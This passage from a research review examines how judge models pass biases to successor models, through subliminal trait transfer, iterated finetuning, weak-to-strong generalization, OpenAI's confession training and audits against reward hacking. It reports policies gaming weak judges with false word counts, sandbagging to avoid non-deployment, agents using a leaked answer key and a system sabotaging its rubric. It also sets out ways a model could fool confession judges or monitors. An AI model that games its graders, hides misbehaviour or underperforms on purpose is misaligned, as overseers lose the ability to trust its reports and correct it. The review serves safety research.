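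| Harsh | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.95* | +0.62* |
| Persuasive | +0.10 | +0.51* | +0.42* | −0.41* |

Students moved towards the judge's trait in four cells and away from it in two. Earlier in training, rudeness had passed to the Qwen student that wrote words, but the effect was no longer established at the end. When Kim and Choi worked out which description each student would choose, the choice moved towards the judge's trait in three cells, by at most one percentage point.

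Kim and Choi conclude that undesirable dispositions reach the student's answers and call this a safety risk in standard GRPO. Those answers are statements like "I am harsh", which the researchers scored by likelihood. They did not measure whether the students became harsher towards users, and a model's description of its manner may be a poor guide to how it behaves.

They suggest measuring emission and absorption before training to screen a judge for unwanted traits. Of these 12 cells, the three with the weakest alignment between judge and student showed no transfer, and the other nine all started in the direction that absorption predicted. Two of those nine later reversed, so the screening could show that a judge is likely to influence a student without predicting which way the student will end up leaning.

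### Judges built on other models

Using a different model from the student as the judge seems to be the most effective safeguard. When Kim and Choi had Llama judge the Qwen student and Qwen judge the Llama student, the judges' scores reflected their animals as strongly as before, but no cell showed established transfer. S averaged 0.002 over all 46 cells, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.005, compared with 0.016 under the same weighting when the student's own model was the judge.

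Using a judge from the student's own family was not enough for transfer either. Kim and Choi retrained eight of the successful cells with two larger judges of 8 billion parameters, one from the student's family and one from the other family. None of the 16 combinations produced established transfer. In the four-stage account, this is a failure of absorption, because a different model's preference produces different lists, which have little to do with the student's own preference.

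This is fairly reassuring about dishonesty passing to a successor. An older, frozen judge like the one in DeepMind's experiment is a different model from its policy, and Kim and Choi found little or no detectable effect from such judges. The risk is greater in self-rewarding training, where judge and policy start as the same model. Changing judges to reduce self-preference would also weaken this channel. But Tang and colleagues found small effects between different models when the student learned from a teacher's text or from its probabilities for each word, so a judge that differs from its policy may still have an effect too small for Kim and Choi to detect.

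### From animals to dishonesty

The experiments show that a judge's ranking of meaningless text can pass on a trait. That dishonesty could be passed on this way is a much larger claim, and neither study used a deceptive judge. The closest trait tested was a love of being persuasive, which is compatible with honesty and gave contradictory results.

The models were small, with students of at most 7 billion parameters, so the results could be misleading in either direction. Magistrali and colleagues note that subliminal learning is weaker in small open models than in the larger ones Cloud and colleagues used, so larger students might absorb more. But larger models also represent honesty and much else differently from small ones, and results about animal names may not carry over.

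A more serious limitation is that both studies scored text by the probability that the judge would have written it, whereas most judges in this field read a rubric and write a verdict or a grade. The probability changes with slight differences in wording that may not affect a written verdict. A judge that only accepts or rejects also gives many answers the same score, which leaves less of a ranking through which a trait could pass. Magistrali and colleagues tried a judge that named its choice, and their results were consistent with this concern but too erratic to settle it.

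A dishonest judge could more easily pass on its dishonesty by accepting false answers to ordinary questions. Zhou's experiment showed how quickly a policy learns to give such answers. The hidden channel matters mainly when a developer has prevented this, for instance by checking every factual answer and using the suspect judge only to grade style.

An experiment on that case would need a deceptive judge, meaning one trained to assert things it can be shown to represent as false. Telling a judge that it loves lying would not be enough, because much of the effect of naming an animal in the instructions appeared whether the judge was told to love or hate the animal. The experiment should therefore compare the deceptive judge with an honest one and with one trained on equally many examples that mention deception but condemn it.

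The judges would then score text that makes no factual claims, using the usual kind of written verdicts. Afterwards, the students would answer questions that they have been shown to know the answers to. If the deceptive judge's students gave more false answers while still knowing the true ones, dishonesty would have passed through the scores. A fall in accuracy alone might just mean that training had damaged their knowledge.

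The experiment would also have to be large. With n pairs of students, Kim and Choi's design has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 2.8/√n standard deviations. That is 0.44 standard deviations for their 40 pairs, and detecting an effect of 0.2 would take 196 pairs. If a deceptive judge raised the rate of false answers from 5% to 5.5%, about the size of the smaller shift in sampled animal choices, detecting the increase would take roughly 31,000 answers from each group of students, before allowing for differences between training runs. Testing the effect on successors would then require repeating the experiment with a judge from an earlier generation, where no effect on animal preferences could be detected.

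## Whether errors grow or fade over several generations

Developers use a judge model's feedback each time they train a new model, so a bias too small to matter in one generation could build up over ten. It could also fade, because each model learns imperfectly from the last. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with chains of up to 20 training cycles. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

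### Traits handed down through text

Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a starting model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits. The traits were sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive manner ("bliss"), pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and reckless financial advice, which served as a stand-in for misalignment. The trained model then answered everyday requests for advice. A fresh copy of the starting model was trained to imitate those answers and then wrote the text used to train the next copy, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

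GPT-4o-mini scored every model from 1 to 100 on its answers to 12 questions per trait. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

With Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B, traits mostly faded or held steady. Passing on more text helped a trait persist. The bliss trait stayed at about the same level when each generation of the Qwen model passed on 250 or 1,000 answers, and in some runs it lasted 20 cycles. With less text, the outcome was erratic. The lucky trait grew when researchers had created it with 24 examples and each generation passed on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle.

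Roe and colleagues took runs in which a trait had grown and repeated them with new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the same first trained model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model too. They also trained four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on free-form documents, and a trait grew in 12 of 270 runs.

When a trait grew, it usually ruined the model's answers. The lucky model ended up writing little but emojis, and a hopeless one repeated "I'm sorry", so a developer would notice. Sycophancy was a partial exception. In the few runs where it grew, the model's answers became repetitive but stayed fluent, and it praised plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

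### Preference training that compounds

In a second set of experiments, Roe and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with DPO, starting each model from its predecessor's parameters. In every pair, they labelled the predecessor's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, without having a judge read either. This set-up represents users who always prefer the newest model.

Under this training, the traits lucky and bliss grew strongly in a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely changed. GPT-4o-mini still rated most answers coherent, although the sentences became very short. Sycophancy was not tested, but Roe and colleagues consider it a natural candidate because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers.

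When each model instead started from the original parameters, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another.

Starting from the predecessor was not enough by itself, since Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they did this with documents. In the DPO runs, each pair also contrasted a newer model with an older one, which pushed the successor further in the same direction. But in the two-round experiment with labels on number lists, the effect of DPO shrank in the second round and the effect of imitation grew. The choice between DPO and imitation therefore doesn't determine whether errors grow or fade.

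The resets probably also worked because training was brief. With pairs like these, the labels reflect how much more likely each answer is under the predecessor than under the original model. At its exact optimum, DPO would add the logarithm of that ratio, divided by β, to the starting model's log-probability. Suppose the two models differ only in how often they show a trait, and the predecessor's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of showing it are 1 higher. With β at 0.4, the highest value tested, training would add 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The successor would be 3.5 above the original if it started from the predecessor and 2.5 above if it started from the original, so the trait would grow either way. In the experiment, each model was trained for a single pass over at most a few hundred pairs, presumably too few to get near that optimum.

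### What every generation already favours

The traits that Roe and colleagues studied were foreign to the starting model. A bias that every generation starts with may behave differently. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) analysed such biases using iterated learning, a theory from research on human culture. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It updates those probabilities on its predecessor's examples, then writes examples for the next learner.

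*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the classical result that a long chain of this kind comes to reflect the prior, whatever the first learner believed. Suppose the prior gives hypothesis A 60% and hypothesis B 40%. If each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, about 60% of long chains will end up holding A. Ren and colleagues instead assume that each learner picks the most probable hypothesis, and prove that a favoured hypothesis then takes over completely, so a modest lean towards A can become a near certainty.

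The fading traits fit this theory quite well. Each new copy in the text experiments started with the original model's prior, which gave little weight to mysticism or misanthropy, and the traits lasted longer when more text passed between generations. The theory's more worrying prediction concerns errors that pretraining has already made likely, such as common misconceptions, which Roe and colleagues did not test. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) reports a right-leaning political bias that kept growing as GPT-2 trained on its own output, even when countermeasures had reduced the general decline in quality. However, GPT-2 is very old and small, and neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

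Ren and colleagues tested the theory on a task with known answers. A language model saw eight examples of which objects made a light go on, inferred a rule, and wrote new examples for the next generation to read in its prompt, so no parameters changed. Without a check, the last generation's rule explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the original eight examples, depending on which of three models was used. The average was 6.6 to 7.0 when each generation checked its own rule against those examples, and 7.4 to 7.7 when a program did the checking. Errors accumulated without a check, and an exact outside check prevented more of them than self-checking did.

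They also trained Llama 2 7B with repeated DPO on its own answers, which another language model ranked for helpfulness. They treated each update as a generation and found that the answers kept getting longer, well beyond the length of answers from a model trained with ordinary RLHF. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but too strong a preference for brevity made the answers less helpful.

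Ren and colleagues interpret the growth in answer length as amplification of the model's prior. The judge's preference for long answers could also have caused it, especially since changing only the judge's instructions changed the result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that repeated preference training can enlarge a bias, but it doesn't show whether the bias came from the policy or the judge.

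### The same push, repeated

A simple calculation illustrates how sycophancy might change over several generations. If agreeing answers score 0.5 points higher and the optimization strength is 2, the one-step covariance result predicts that the log-odds of agreeing with a false premise rise by 1, which takes the rate of agreement from 20% to 40%. The table continues the calculation under different assumptions about later generations.

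| Assumption | Start | First | Second | Third | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from its predecessor, log-odds rise by 1 each time | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% | Near 100% |
| Starts from its predecessor, each rise is half the last | 20% | 40% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| Starts from the original model, log-odds rise by 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every policy reaches the optimum under its KL penalty, that the penalty is relative to the policy's starting model, and that the prompts stay the same. The first row also assumes that agreeing answers keep the same lead in every generation. In the second row, the rises add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 2. This could happen, for example, if the lead halved each generation, or if other training removed half of the accumulated rise before each new push of 1.

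Steady growth can look harmless at first. If agreement starts at 1% and its log-odds rise by 1 each generation, it reaches 2.7%, 6.9%, 17% and then 36%. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor on a few hundred questions might dismiss the first increase as noise.

### Students that improve on their teacher

Errors can also shrink between generations, because a capable student doesn't have to copy all its teacher's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could do.

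*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their measure of success, the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (large model with correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a teacher of about GPT-2's ability, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This required an extra term in the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions. Fine-tuning on the weak labels without that term fell well short of GPT-4's full ability, which Burns and colleagues took as a sign that methods like RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models. The confidence term helps when the student is right where its teacher is wrong, but it could presumably also entrench the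 student's own misconceptions.

Random mistakes in a teacher's labels tend to disappear over generations because they give the student model no pattern to learn, but the student can learn a consistent bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves for a class of regression problems that a student trained on biased labels from a weaker model does not converge on the truth.

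Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a simple linear student inherits the part of its teachers' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A teacher's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how good its student will be. Li and Cai also prove that a developer can't always identify the better teacher from unlabelled data, however much they have. The developer needs some correct labels, and the number depends on how the teachers' lessons differ, not on the size of the student's representation.

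The gain can be large under favourable conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in certain two-layer networks the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. With other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or absent. Researchers disagree about what produces these gains more generally. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations based on the student's greater capacity, stronger regularization (limits on how closely the student fits the labels), and stopping training before the student learns the teacher's errors.

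In all of this work, the teacher's labels are fixed before the student learns from them. A judge's mistakes do more harm in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps generating new answers and is rewarded for those that exploit the mistakes. DeepMind's policy first outperformed its judge and then learned to exploit it.

### How much fresh data a chain needs

A chain of models can also receive new information from outside. Research on model collapse, the decline in quality and variety when models train repeatedly on their own output, gives some idea of how much is needed. In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) analyse a simple language model that estimates the probability of each next word. In every generation, a share α of the training sample is new real text, and the previous model writes the rest. If the sample size n and the share α stay constant, the expected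 squared error settles at

R₀ / (1 − ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − α)²)

where R₀ is the first model's error. With a large sample, this is 1.3 times the original error when half of the text is new and 5.3 times when a tenth is. Without any new text, it is n times the original error. If the sample grows without limit while the real share stays above some minimum, the error falls to zero.

Keeping old data can also limit errors. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that under certain smoothness conditions, models stay close to the truth if every generation trains on all the earlier data, even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also construct models that collapse quickly even though the original data remains in the training set. Bakshi and Chakraborty argue that accumulating old data can't make later models better than the first, because it adds no new information.

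These results concern random sampling error. A biased judge adds error in the same direction each time, so the error keeps growing unless correction removes as much as the judge adds. In the sycophancy illustration, if other training removes half of the accumulated rise before each new push, agreement levels off at 65%. If it removes only a tenth, the total rise approaches 10 and agreement exceeds 99.9%.

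The data must also address the specific bias. New human writing about cooking is unlikely to stop a model from agreeing with false claims about astronomy, and new human labels may themselves slightly favour agreement. Answers checked against reliable sources are a more direct remedy.

### Keeping, updating or replacing the judge

To correct an inherited error, a judge needs information from outside the policy's answer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a citation that looks complete. The citing text is the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so only a search of the literature can show whether it does.

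A developer also has to decide whether to freeze or update the judge between generations. A frozen judge keeps the same standard, so its scores for different generations are comparable and its bias can't grow. But successors may become too capable for it to judge reliably, and if each model starts from its predecessor, the same bias pushes each one in the same direction. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used a fixed evaluator for ten generations of models trained on generated text. Keeping the 70% of passages it rated highest preserved a systematic relation between the form and meaning of sentences, while keeping a random 70% did not. They didn't measure whether the filtering also preserved truthfulness.

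A judge updated alongside the policy can keep up with the policy's abilities but may also become more lenient. In Zhou's self-play, inflated acceptance hadn't faded after five rounds, though it had little room left to grow.

When the judge is replaced in each generation, the newest finished model grades the next one. This helps if newer models know more and flatter less, as some do. But if a judge's own sycophancy affects its verdicts, the bias can compound even when every policy starts from the same original model. Suppose the advantage a judge gives to agreeing answers is proportional to how often the judge itself agrees with false premises. A judge that agrees 20% of the time adds 1 to the log-odds of agreement and produces a successor that agrees 40% of the time. When that successor becomes the judge, it adds about 2, so the next model agrees 65% of the time, and the one after that 87%.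 The proportionality is an assumption, but the example shows that the bias can keep growing after the policy is reset if the judge is inherited.

Zhou tested an updated judge against known answers over five rounds, but only on school arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues also tested their self-rewarding models on factual questions, but for only two rounds. DeepMind measured accuracy with a frozen judge, but for only one generation of policy. Ren and colleagues used a fixed program as the checker over many generations, but no model's parameters changed. None of these experiments used a separate judge that was replaced in each generation, as happens when a company has each released model grade its successor.

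## A separate reward for honesty: OpenAI's confessions

In the experiments described so far, a model that earned reward with a false statement had no incentive to admit it. Debate, a penalty for agreement and judges that commit to their own answer first all try to stop the false statement from earning reward. In December 2025 OpenAI instead tried rewarding honesty separately. After the model answers, a message prompts it to report where the answer fell short, and a judge rewards this report, which OpenAI calls a confession, only for its honesty. A model that cheats and then confesses keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the confession.

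### An answer and its confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a three-part confession. The model lists everything the answer should have done, including what the user only implied. It then assesses whether the answer did each of these things, and finally lists any uncertainties and judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never changes the answer's reward.

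One prompt was to write a letter in which a famous chef describes trying a new sport, in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, the model noted that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then wrote a word count after each sentence. The third sentence is labelled "(12)" but has 20 words in the published translation. In its confession, the model reported that it had described the sport as requested but had not met the word counts, despite labelling every sentence as if it had met them.

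OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way, using relatively little data and computing power. According to ML Safety Newsletter's outside summary, which shares the title *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* with OpenAI's paper, the model trained on ordinary tasks, and 25% of the time it learned from its confession instead of the task.

### When honesty earns more

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues, who worked on the method, concede that a model could fool the confession judge, but argue that telling the truth is usually an easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model earns more reward on average by using the trick. If it then denies the trick in its confession, it might fool the judge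 50% of the time too. It could instead show the judge exactly how the trick worked, which would earn more reward than denying it if the judge confirms such admissions more than 50% of the time.

They expect this because a model that cheated on purpose already has the evidence of it, and because a judge can more easily verify one stated fault than search a whole answer for unstated ones.

Let v be the probability that the judge rewards a true admission, and t the probability that it rewards a false denial. An honest confession earns more reward on average if v is greater than t. For answers that fell short, v − t is the multiplier J from Gupta and Joshi's review. The confession judge can therefore be quite poor, as long as its J is positive on the answers where the policy misbehaved. For example, if v is 60% and t is 50%, admitting the misbehavior still earns more than denying it.

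*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar condition without confessions. In one of its tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. It earns a reward b for replying "correct", and nothing checks that answer. It earns r for replying "buggy", but only if it also gives an input on which the program demonstrably fails. If a proportion p of the inputs it gives for buggy programs make them fail, honesty about those programs should earn more on average when p × r exceeds b. The two code models began with p at 0.735 and 0.708, so equal rewards would have favoured calling buggy programs "correct".

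The prediction held up fairly well across programming, logic and school mathematics. When p × r started above b, no run ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Most runs that started well below b did, though a few that started just below it recovered because the model got better at proving its honest answers. Some runs that started just above b moved towards bluffing before they recovered, so an early test could have been misleading. In one of the logic settings, a simple classifier could still read the truth from the model's internal activations after its honesty had collapsed, so a confession might have brought it out.

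A much larger reward for honesty caused a different error. With p × r at three times b, the two code models identified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Calling a correct program buggy never earned a reward, but the habit of reporting bugs had spread from the buggy programs. These were small models, but the result suggests that a large bonus for admissions could teach a model to confess to faults it doesn't have.

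### How much went unconfessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on datasets unlike its training data, chosen to provoke it into inventing facts, disobeying instructions, reward hacking or scheming (covertly pursuing another goal). Averaged over these tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not of the cases in which the model misbehaved. The model would have hidden about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved half the time, and 22% if it misbehaved a fifth of the time. The average alone therefore doesn't show how far a developer can trust a confession that reports no misbehaviour.

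Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. They gave another model a definition of the bad behaviour in each test and had it classify the confessions. When the answer contained no bad behaviour, training changed little, because the model already reported this correctly most of the time. When the answer did contain it, training made the model much more likely to report that the behaviour had made it fail an objective. Before training, it had often reported being unsure.

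Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The prompt told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Discussing the result, one of the researchers agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it.

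### Training with a judge that can't count

The most informative experiment used a weaker OpenAI model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, as in the chef's letter. The judge was bad at counting, and the policy learned to get its approval by adding false word counts such as "(12)". The judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules, as judges did in the experiments by Zhou and DeepMind. But the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the policy confessed to nearly every failure.

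A policy that always confessed would also have reached nearly 100% on the answers that failed. However, the confessions remained accurate when the answers followed the instructions, which counts against that explanation. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to exploit a judge in one role and be honest with it in another.

Word counts suit the method unusually well because the fault is visible in the answer. Once the confession identifies a particular sentence, even a weak judge has a good chance of confirming the fault. If the model instead confessed to inventing an obscure date, the judge would have nothing similar to check.

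### Faults that a confession can miss

OpenAI reports that almost all the unconfessed failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. That is reassuring about the model's intentions, but a model can confess only the falsehoods it recognizes, and a successor might inherit many that it doesn't. For example, if a policy has learned from an earlier model's verdicts that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and no longer represents the correct fact, it will honestly report that an answer repeating the claim was accurate.

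Models recognize much of their own cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents had cheated to satisfy a test that conflicted with its specification. In 97% of them, two judges found that the agent's reasoning had recognized the conflict. The agents disclosed it at least partly in only 55%, often in neutral terms such as "calibration expectation". They had not been trained to confess, so a confession could still have revealed much of the misbehaviour they knew about.

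A harder problem arises when the judge can't check the confession. A reader commenting online on the post by Barak and colleagues argued that a model might tamper with a measurement in a way people would struggle to notice. It could then report what a person would have concluded from the visible evidence, or present some trivial fault as the worst thing it had done. That report would be as hard to check as the original answer, and the judge might reward it for sounding frank.

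Another comment gave an example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding a true admission and marking it down. If a successful report earns a reward of 1, the model receives 0.999 on average for staying silent and 0.95 for admitting the tampering. Here t is greater than v, so the training favours concealment.

In reply, one of the researchers said that OpenAI was exploring giving the judge more computing time than the policy, and heavily penalizing confessions that leave out tampering. In the example, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the ordinary reward, because the judge would so rarely have reason to apply it. A better judge seems more promising, but the original difficulty was finding a judge that can keep up with the policy.

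The researcher also argued that a policy can't perfectly predict which false reports will succeed, so admitting a fault is often safer. Training might even make honest confession a reflex. A model might then spoil its confession by inserting misleading material into its own context, and the researcher acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. One reader suggested training on tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, so the judge would know the right confession in advance. CriticGPT's training used inserted bugs in much the same way. It is unknown whether honesty about planted cheating would extend to other kinds of cheating.

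A detailed and embarrassing confession may be untrue. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model whose confession was specific and sounded sinister, but matched none of the hidden traits the researchers had implanted in other models. A judge that rewards detail without checking it could teach a policy to invent faults.

### Confessions outside the experiment

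Confessions and answers come from the same parameters, as with DeepMind's solver and critic, so training a model to confess could affect its answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small separate set of parameters, which stays off while the main model answers. It also reports that other researchers found that models trained to admit factual mistakes became more willing to admit hidden objectives.

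The evidence for confessions comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Barak and colleagues point out that the judge needs no reference answers, so developers could add confessions to all their reinforcement learning tasks, including those not designed as safety tests. They present this as a plan, and in the discussion section they say the method needs more study before they deploy it.

They also compared confessions with the model's written reasoning as a source of information for a monitoring program. In many tests, monitors did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases. Many of these tests were about whether a hint had influenced the model, and being influenced by a hint isn't necessarily misbehaviour. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may honestly answer the questions put to it in a confession and still not mention a problem nobody thought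 to ask about.

### Auditing the answers a judge accepts

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the policy's own account can have experts check some of the judge's labels. In a hidden audit, the results stay out of training, as with the program that exposed inflated verdicts in Zhou's experiment. Suppose experts examine 400 randomly chosen answers that the judge accepted and find 40 of them wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise to 20% in the next generation. The experts would also need to check some rejected answers to find out whether the judge is discouraging correct ones.

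A hidden audit only detects the problem, whereas *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fed audit results back into training. It used small models that had learned to cheat on a weaker automatic test in about a quarter of their answers. A stronger test could detect the cheating, but the researchers assumed that running it on every answer would cost too much.

They found that randomly choosing which answers to check wastes much of the budget, because GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question. Suppose one answer out of four passes the simple test by cheating, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. After subtracting the average, GRPO reinforces the cheating answer with a weight of +0.75. If three of the four pass by cheating, each gets a weight of only +0.25. One check therefore prevents more harm in a group where few answers passed.

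The size of the penalty also matters. If the audit lowers the lone cheating answer's score from 1 to 0, all four scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. If the audit lowers it to −1, the push changes from +0.75 to −0.75, and training discourages the cheating.

Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing which answers to audit on a set of programming problems, with this larger penalty and a budget of a third of the passing answers. The rates cover the last 10 of 40 training steps, over three runs:

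| Answers audited | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Individual answers chosen at random | 46–56% |
| All passing answers in randomly chosen groups | 36–52% |
| All passing answers in the groups with the fewest passes | Near zero |

The last method also used about half as many checks as the other two, because there were fewer passing answers to audit once the cheating had stopped. On a second task, it was about as accurate as auditing every passing answer, with 28% as many checks.

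These results show that targeted audits can stop reward hacking, provided the auditor is reliable. Li and colleagues used a program as the auditor and assumed that the policy couldn't influence the program's errors. They did not test audits by human experts, who are slower and might also be persuaded by a wrong answer.

### Mechanical checks that overrule the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve themselves by rewriting a model's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts. The model's parameters don't change, but each new version of the instructions must score higher, so the system can learn to exploit its evaluator much as a trained policy does.

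In an early version, the system replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the scoring program silently substituted a 3 out of 5 for every missing grade. These 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real grades, so the system selected the broken version as an improvement. In another case, agents found a stored answer key and scored 100% on a test where they scored 68% without it. The perfect score revealed the cheating because one question had a wrong reference answer, so no honest agent could have passed it.

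Wahi now plants such questions deliberately and calls them canary cases. Simple programs check the format of each proposed change, limit its size and search it for instructions to read files. A language model then reviews the change, but it can't approve anything the programs have rejected. Finally, the system runs the tests again and reverses any change that lowers the score. In about 50 rounds of revision, these checks stopped 13 changes:

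| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The score fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed the impossible question | 1 |

The first row is the best evidence for the final test, because the language model had approved all six changes. One of them reduced the score on a set of tests from 89% to 33%. But the total of 13 probably overstates the benefit, because the last two rows appear to be the incidents that led Wahi to introduce the checks. The rejections for too many examples also happened partly because the system's written rules allowed more examples than its programs did.

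Wahi also keeps some test cases out of the revision process and uses only their overall score. In the largest set, the score rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi takes this as evidence that the improvement was real, but a gain of 10.5 points on 19 cases amounts to only two cases. Most of the other hidden sets contained four to eight cases, too few to detect anything but a large failure.

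The report comes from one researcher, and its agents, judges and reviewers all belonged to a single model family. It shows that mechanical checks caught particular failures in one system, but it doesn't show how many they missed. A program also can't tell whether a contract clause is unfair, so the language model's opinion still matters in many cases.

### Records of who or what labelled the data

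Reference scores can come from a model. In one of Wahi's tests, a judge graded the quality of 54 collections of code. Senior engineers had provided reference scores for 15 of them, and a language model had scored the other 39 after being adjusted until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. When Wahi made the judge give its reasons before its score, the number of exact matches with the reference scores rose from 23 to 28. Since most of the reference scores came from a model, the gain may partly reflect closer agreement between two models.

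The judge had agreed with people on 80% of the 15-item subset Wahi had tuned it on, but on only 52% of the full set. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. If this was the subset the engineers had scored, the change from human to model labels could also have contributed. Reporting agreement separately for human and model labels would help distinguish these explanations, but the developer can do this only if it has recorded where each label came from.

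A useful record of feedback to a successor would include the version of the model that gave each label, its rubric, any reference answer, and everything else it was shown. That last item can include the policy's private reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the outside safety research organization Redwood Research, describes OpenAI's disclosure that some of the graders used to train its recent models had access to this reasoning. A reward based on that reasoning could teach a policy to conceal its intentions there, making the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

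A record of this kind would let a developer find every label a faulty judge produced and retrain without them. Keeping such records is only a recommendation so far, and neither Wahi's report nor the Redwood review tests whether it reduces the errors that successors inherit.
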